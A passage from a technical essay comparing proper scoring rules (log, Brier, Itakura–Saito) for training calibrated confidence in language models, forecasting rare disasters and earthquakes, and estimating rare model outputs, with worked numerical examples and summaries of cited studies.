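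Limited capacity is one possible obstacle, because lowering the stated confidence for one kind of question may also lower it for another.

Another is imprecision. A program draws the model's words at random, including the stated number, so the same model may state different numbers for the same answer. Suppose the stated number always lands 20 points above or below a target. If the true chance is 70%, the best target is still 70% under the Brier penalty, but it is 60% under the hybrid, so the model states 40% or 80%. Further training could reduce this scatter, which would also reduce the lean.

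Incomplete training probably explains most of the large biases. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5 was overconfident by 46 to 76 points, depending on the data set, and most of the remaining biases are also toward overconfidence. After training on HotpotQA with Overconfidence-1000, it still stated an average confidence of 98.5% while answering 65% of questions correctly. If we treat all questions as equally hard, stating 65% instead would raise its reward by only 0.011 per question, compared with 0.112 under the Brier penalty. The model can state lower confidence, because it does so under other rewards.

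The scores support the same conclusion. On each of the four data sets, a model trained on another reward in the range received a higher Brier-based reward than the model trained on that reward. This could not happen among models of the same kind with unlimited data and complete training. On BigMath, the model trained with Underconfidence-4 averaged 0.527, compared with 0.515 for the model trained on the Brier-based reward.

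Harder test questions may add to the overconfidence on HotpotQA. The training questions were a mixture of easy, medium and hard, but the test questions were all hard. A model that was perfectly calibrated on the training questions could therefore be overconfident on the test, whichever reward it was trained with.

Limited capacity may account for some of the small, consistent differences between the hybrid and the Brier penalty, but the experiments can't show this. A better test would start from a finished model and freeze its answers, so that accuracy stays fixed while the model learns to state its confidence. Researchers could then train only the stated confidence under each reward, with penalties scaled to similar sizes, once from an overconfident start and once from an underconfident one. A bias that differs between the two starts would indicate incomplete training. If both runs settled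 on the same bias, in the direction the reward favors, and a larger model showed less of it, limited capacity would be the likely cause.

### Log penalties and other methods

A log penalty can work if it is small enough. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by 0.19 and set the lowest confidence the model could state at 0.5%, which together remove the incentive to answer wrongly. Capping the penalty would also bound the reward, but it can make the rule improper, because a model with a very small chance of being correct would then score better on average by stating 0% than by stating that chance.

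With the small log penalty, Qwen 2.5 was as accurate as when it was rewarded only for correctness, but its average bias was larger than with the Brier penalty on all four data sets. The full-size log penalty gave the lowest calibration error on HotpotQA, 8 points, among the models that still answered questions. On BigMath, it made the model underconfident by 8 points. The full-size penalty therefore strongly corrected overconfidence where it didn't destroy accuracy.

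The danger disappears if the model can't influence the outcome. Turtel and colleagues could safely train their event-forecasting models on a pure log reward because the models couldn't change the events. Damani and colleagues separated the two tasks by training a second model to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. The second model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 7 points with the log rule and 9 with the Brier rule. On the other data sets, the error was 24 points with the log rule and 33 with the Brier rule, and the log-trained predictor also had the better Brier score.

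Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. Their method reads off the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100, and minimises the average squared error,

Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model does best to put all its probability on the number nearest the true chance. The loss grades only the confidence attached to an answer the model has already given, so it doesn't reward choosing a wrong one.

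After this training, the calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 48 points to 4 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 68 to 10 for a Ministral model of the same size. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell only from 63 to 42. The Brier rule favors neither overconfidence nor underconfidence, and Damani and colleagues reached an error of 3 points with a closely related Qwen model. The remaining error is therefore more likely due to the training than to the rule or the model's capacity.

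A more recent method asks the model for two numbers, its confidence c in the answer and its confidence r in the reasoning behind it. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, start from the reward of Damani and colleagues and subtract a further penalty:

Correct answer: λ₁(c − r)²

Wrong answer: λ₂r².

They intend this to prevent high confidence in an answer with flawed reasoning, but it also makes the reward improper. If λ₁ and λ₂ both equal λ, the model does best to state r = pc and

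c = p / (1 + λp(1 − p)),

which is always below the true chance. With λ = 0.5, for example, a model with a true chance of 70% should state 63%. Unequal settings also push the best number below the truth.

Lee and Lee compared their method with the original reward on mathematics and on other kinds of questions. The table gives their averages.

| Model and reward | Accuracy, maths | Calibration error, maths | Calibration error, other questions |
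|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 56.9% | 40 points | 50 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness minus Brier | 54.8% | 22 points | 20 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with the second confidence | 56.5% | 18 points | 16 points |
| Qwen3-8B, correctness only | 66.6% | 32 points | 48 points |
| Qwen3-8B, correctness minus Brier | 66.0% | 16 points | 22 points |
| Qwen3-8B, with the second confidence | 66.1% | 15 points | 17 points |

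The Brier-based reward does worse here than the 10 points Damani and colleagues reported for mathematics, perhaps because Lee and Lee added problems from difficult competitions. They describe the models trained with the original reward as still overconfident, especially on unfamiliar questions. Some of their improvement may therefore come from a general push towards lower stated confidence, which would offset the remaining overconfidence even if the model judges its reasoning poorly. If so, the same penalty would make an already calibrated model underconfident.

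## Rare disasters and the cost of each rule's errors

A model that states its confidence as a whole percentage has to round both one in a thousand and one in a million to 0%. The difference between these probabilities is negligible for most purposes, but if they refer to a large enough disaster, it determines whether people should take precautions. The log and Brier rules penalize such errors very differently.

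### Which error a limited learner corrects first

Suppose a water company uses one learner for two questions. After a certain kind of storm, the true chance that its dam fails is one in a thousand, but the learner reports one in a million. The true chance that the reservoir will be full by the weekend is 50%, but the learner reports 55%. The divergences are:

| Error | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
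| One in a million instead of one in a thousand | 0.0059 | 0.000002 | 0.0000005 |
| 55% instead of 50% | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0035 |

If the two questions are equally common and the learner can correct only one error, it corrects the one about the dam under the log rule and the one about the reservoir under the other two rules. Under the Brier rule, it would correct the dam error only if the dam question came up more than 2,500 times as often as the reservoir question. Under the log rule, it would correct the reservoir error instead if the reservoir question came up just 20% more often than the dam question.

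Suppose the company can lower the water level after a storm, which costs 1 and reliably prevents a failure. A failure costs 5,000, so the decision threshold is 1/5,000, or 0.02%. At the true chance of 0.1%, leaving the reservoir full costs 5 on average, so the company should lower it. If the company relies on the report of one in a million, it expects to lose only 0.005 and leaves the reservoir full. Its regret is 5 − 1 = 4 per storm.

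The 55% report misleads only people with thresholds between 50% and 55%. If a precaution also costs them 1, their regret is at most 0.09.

The Brier rule doesn't reflect this contrast because it weights all thresholds equally after scaling each person's two possible costs to add up to one. On that scale, the regret is 0.0008 for the dam and up to 0.05 for the reservoir. If we instead measure each person's regret in units of what their precaution costs, we divide it by their threshold t, so treating everyone equally gives each threshold a weight of 1/t. For small t, this is almost exactly the log rule's weight.

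### What a small divergence guarantees

A forecaster often doesn't know the users' thresholds, but she can still limit their regret. A report q misleads only people whose thresholds lie between q and the true probability p, so on the scale where costs add up to one, nobody's regret exceeds |p − q|. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier divergence is 2(p − q)². The log divergence is never smaller, because its threshold weight, 1/(t(1 − t)), is at least 4 everywhere, and a constant weight of 4 gives exactly 2(p − q)². This is Pinsker's inequality for two outcomes. If a disaster costs D, both rules therefore guarantee that

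regret ≤ D √(divergence/2).

This guarantee is weak when the stakes are high. For example, guaranteeing that the company's regret stays below 0.1 would require a divergence of less than one billionth.

The log rule also limits the ratio of the two probabilities. If the report is too low by a factor of k, the log divergence is at least

p (log k − 1 + 1/k).

For the dam, a report below the 0.02% threshold is too low by a factor of more than five, so its log divergence is at least 0.0008. If the divergence is any smaller, the company is certain to lower the reservoir. Under the Brier rule, the divergence must be below about 0.0000013 to guarantee the same decision. On the 50% question, these limits correspond to errors of 2 percentage points under the log rule and 0.08 percentage points under the Brier rule.

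This protection weakens as the disaster becomes rarer, because p multiplies the whole expression. If the true chance is one in a million and the learner reports one in a billion, the log divergence is only 0.000006, the same as for an error of about 0.17 percentage points on the 50% question. If the disaster would cost five million, the regret is again 4. The guarantee also weakens when the forecaster knows only the average divergence over many situations. If dangerous storms make up 1% of cases, an average of 0.0008 could come entirely from a divergence of 0.08 on those storms.

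### Ranking earthquake forecasts

Chances of one in a thousand are realistic for earthquakes. Seismologists estimated roughly that chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck in 2009. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2022) studies how the log and Brier rules rank forecasts at such low probabilities.

Serafini and colleagues first tested the rules on a region of 10,000 cells, each with the same chance of an earthquake. One forecaster gave every cell a 0.1% chance, and the other gave every cell a third of that. A forecaster won only if the confidence interval for the expected difference in score excluded zero. When 0.1% was correct, the right forecaster won 30% of the time under the log rule and 21% under the Brier rule. When the lower forecast was correct, the right forecaster won 15% of the time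 under both rules. Most comparisons had no winner, and the wrong forecaster almost never won.

The Brier and log rules differ only when exactly 12 earthquakes occur. As with a learner that must choose between two fixed levels, each rule has its own threshold for switching from the lower forecast to the higher one. The threshold is 6.7 earthquakes per 10,000 cells for the Brier rule and 6.1 for the log rule. With 12 earthquakes, the confidence interval for the true rate starts at 6.2, just above the log rule's threshold and below the Brier rule's.

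The second test used a real five-year forecast for 8,993 cells covering Italy. The researchers treated it as the truth and compared it with versions that multiplied every probability by the same factor. A forecast a thousand times too low scored better than one four times too high under the Brier rule, but worse under the log rule. For a single cell with a small true chance p, the log divergence is about 5.9p for the low forecast and 1.6p for the high one, while the Brier divergences are about 2p² and 18p². Under the Brier rule, a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast more than twice the true chance.

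Serafini and colleagues suggest the log rule for systems that trigger alarms, where overconfidence could put lives at risk. They suggest the Brier rule where the log rule's strict penalty is undesirable, for instance when weighting several models in a combined forecast. Both are safer than the gambling score some seismologists had used, which is improper when it compares forecasts with a reference. In the first test, where the correct probability was 0.1% and the reference forecast was five times too high, the gambling score picked the wrong forecaster 33% of the time and almost never picked the right one.

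### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers who estimate how often a language model does something dangerous face the same choice of loss. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a given token would be a model's top choice on random inputs, using three small models. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs.

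Under squared error, the few most probable tokens would have dominated the results. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − log(p/q) − 1,

which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q. It is the divergence of a proper rule with threshold weight 1/t². We get this weight if we spread users' thresholds evenly over the orders of magnitude and measure each user's regret in units of what their precaution costs.

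*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) generalises the weight to 1/t^α, where a larger α puts more weight on low thresholds. The table shows the effect of α when all the probabilities are small.

| Threshold weight | Rule | Divergence when truth and report are both ten times smaller | Penalty for a report ten times too high, relative to one ten times too low |
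|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Brier | 100 times smaller | 100 |
| 1/t | Log, approximately | 10 times smaller | 4.8 |
| 1/t^1.5 | | 3.2 times smaller | 1 |
| 1/t² | Itakura–Saito | Unchanged | 0.21 |

The log rule penalises a tenfold overestimate more than a tenfold underestimate. It penalises underestimates more only when both errors are the same size in percentage points. Someone who thinks a tenfold underestimate of a danger is worse than a tenfold overestimate needs a setting above 1.5.

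Many of the methods produced estimates of zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula that replaced zeros with small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu object that fitting the formula requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They instead use the weight (t + ε)^(−α), where the small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero.

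The weight a loss gives to overestimates and underestimates can change which method looks best. One of Wu and Hilton's methods tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Under losses that treat both directions about equally, a new method from Parulekar and Liu beat it on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. Under losses that penalize underestimates heavily, including Itakura–Saito, the older method could win because its tendency to overestimate helped it avoid the largest penalties.

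Wu and Hilton also reported a simpler measure, the squared difference between the logarithms of p and q, with similar results. But this measure is not proper, which matters when an estimator is uncertain. Suppose an estimator assigns equal probability to two values for the dam's true chance of failure, one in a thousand and one in ten million. Under any proper rule, its best report is the average, 0.05%, which correctly leads the company to lower the reservoir. Under the squared log difference, its best report is 0.001%, far below the company's threshold.

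Measures based on logarithms are still common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) judged its estimates of how often models give harmful answers by their average log-ratio to estimates from 10,000 samples per question. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported both absolute and log errors, because absolute errors reveal mistakes about large probabilities and log errors reveal mistakes about small ones. It also counted underestimates, which could give developers a false sense of security. When using at most 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of up to 90,000, its method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

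Even an estimate that is accurate by all of these measures applies only to the kind of inputs used to produce it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers to artificially generated prompts. The estimates varied substantially with how the researchers generated the prompts, and the researchers warn against treating the estimates as rates in actual use.

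### The dispute over the log rule's sensitivity

The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the log rule is too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities, and argued for the quadratic (Brier) rule instead. He also wanted the expected loss from a wrong report, relative to reporting the truth, to stay the same when the truth and the report are swapped. The quadratic rule meets this condition. Under the log rule, the loss is about six times as large when the truth is one in a thousand and the report is one in a million as when the two are swapped.

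This sensitivity can make a ranking depend on a single event. Suppose one forecaster reports 55% on every question whose true probability is 50%, while another correctly reports 50%. The first gives the dam one chance in a thousand of failing, the second gives it one in a million, and it fails. The failure adds 6.9 more to the second forecaster's log loss than to the first's, which outweighs the first forecaster's errors on about 1,370 of the 50% questions. Under the Brier rule, the failure adds only 0.004 more, which is less than one of those errors adds.

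Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the recorded failure is real. If the forecasters disagree about the danger, a real failure is strong evidence that the second forecaster was wrong, and the Brier score almost ignores it. But a false record of a failure would affect the log score just as much as a real one, and it is better to ignore such an observation, as with the faulty thermometer.

The log rule can also produce false alarms. If a learner can report only one in a million or one in a thousand, it switches to the higher report at a true chance of about 0.014% under the log rule and 0.05% under the Brier rule. Suppose the true chance is 0.03%. The log learner then reports one in a thousand and the Brier learner one in a million. The water company, with its threshold of 0.02%, does better with the log learner. A second company that would lose only 2,000 in a disaster has a threshold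 of 0.05%, so if it relies on the log learner, it spends 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.6. A false alarm costs at most the price of the precaution, whereas a missed danger can cost thousands of times as much. But if real dangers are rare, frequent false alarms may still cost more in total than missed dangers.

A limited learner that makes fewer errors about rare dangers may make more errors elsewhere. The log learner did this at moderate probabilities when it fitted a logistic curve to log-odds that levelled off.

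*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* defends the log rule because it is local, meaning that the loss depends only on the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier rule and the other non-local rules in the paper, a forecast can give the actual outcome many times more probability than a rival does and still score worse. Suppose a machine can fail in 100 ways. One engineer gives 10% to the actual cause and 90% to a single wrong one, while another gives 1% to each. The first has a Brier loss of 1.62 and the second 0.99, although the first gave the actual cause ten times as much probability. The log rule ranks the first engineer higher, with a loss of 2.3 against 4.6.

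The Brier ranking is defensible here, since the first engineer was 90% sure of the wrong cause and would probably have sent the repair crew to the wrong part. The argument also doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions, where the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other. Both rules are therefore local for a question like whether the dam will fail, and the choice between them depends only on how much each threshold should count. The paper recommends including the log score in every evaluation, alongside other scores.

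### Giving low thresholds more weight

The most direct remedy is a rule with more weight at low thresholds. Elliott and colleagues mention natural disasters as a case where a symmetric weight may be wrong, and discuss imported plants or animals that might become invasive. Consumers suffer most if inspectors pass a dangerous import, and importers suffer most if inspectors reject a safe one. A rule with weight 1/t at threshold t favours the consumers. It leaves the divergence for the dam error at 0.0059 but reduces the divergence for reporting 55% instead of 50% from 0.0050 to 0.0023.

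The Itakura–Saito weight separates the two errors much more, with a divergence of 992 for the dam error and 0.0044 for the other. It works well for comparing estimates with known probabilities, but it is a risky training loss. When no disaster happens, the loss from a report of q is log q, which falls to minus infinity as q approaches zero. A learner could therefore lower its average loss without limit by pushing its report towards zero for one kind of storm that has never caused a failure in its data.

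Adding a small constant to t in the weight, as Parulekar and Liu do, prevents this. With a constant of 0.01%, the divergence is 7.5 for the dam error but still only 0.14 for reporting 90% when the truth is 50%, so a limited learner would give up nearly all its accuracy on ordinary questions to get the rare danger right. If the company knows its threshold, it can concentrate the weight there, as in the tests on loans and diabetes, but it runs the same risk of a noisy fit.

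No choice of weight can make up for missing data. If the true chance of failure in each storm is one in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 storms will pass without a failure. A learner that reports separately for this kind of storm would then score best on its data by reporting zero, under any of these rules. Even with about ten expected events, the earthquake test usually couldn't distinguish a correct forecast from one a third as high.

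### A separate model for the danger

The company could instead train a second model that forecasts only dam failures. Because it would not have to answer ordinary questions, it could use all its capacity to distinguish dangerous storms from safe ones. The choice of rule would then matter less, although the log rule would still give a much stronger training signal at low probabilities.

The company could also train this model on a sample that keeps every storm with a failure but only one in 100 of the storms without a failure. In that sample the odds of failure are 100 times higher, so a true chance of 0.1% becomes 9.1%, and a report of one in a million becomes 0.01%. The Brier divergence between them is 0.017, more than three times the divergence between 50% and 55%. After training, the company divides the reported odds by 100 to recover the real probability. This method, which statisticians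 call case-control sampling, makes better use of the learner's capacity but adds no failures to the data. The company also has to know in advance which danger to model.

### One predictor for many losses

Omniprediction is an attempt to serve users with different losses through a single predictor. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues introduced it in *Omnipredictors* (2021). Each user takes the predictor's report and chooses the action that would be best if the report were true. Given a class of simple models, such as linear ones, and a large family of losses, the predictor is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in the family, the user's loss is at most slightly higher than that of the best simple model fitted to that loss.

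"Omnipredictors" proves that a stronger form of calibration, called multicalibration, is enough for one set of reports to serve a broad family of convex losses. Multicalibration requires the errors among cases with the same report to average roughly zero, even when the cases are weighted by the output of any simple model in the class. A training procedure can achieve this by repeatedly finding a simple model whose output still correlates with the errors and using it to correct the reports.

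The resulting predictor combines many simple models, much as boosting does, and usually lies outside the original class. Omniprediction can therefore help when the simple models have the wrong form, but only if the learner has the capacity to use a more complex one. The guarantee is also only relative to the simple models, so if none of them detects the danger to the dam, an omnipredictor may miss it too.

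High stakes are a problem here too, because the guarantee allows a small fixed error on a scale where each user's costs add up to one. If that error is 0.001, it amounts to 5 per storm for the water company, which has 5,000 at stake. The company would lose the same amount on average by ignoring the danger.
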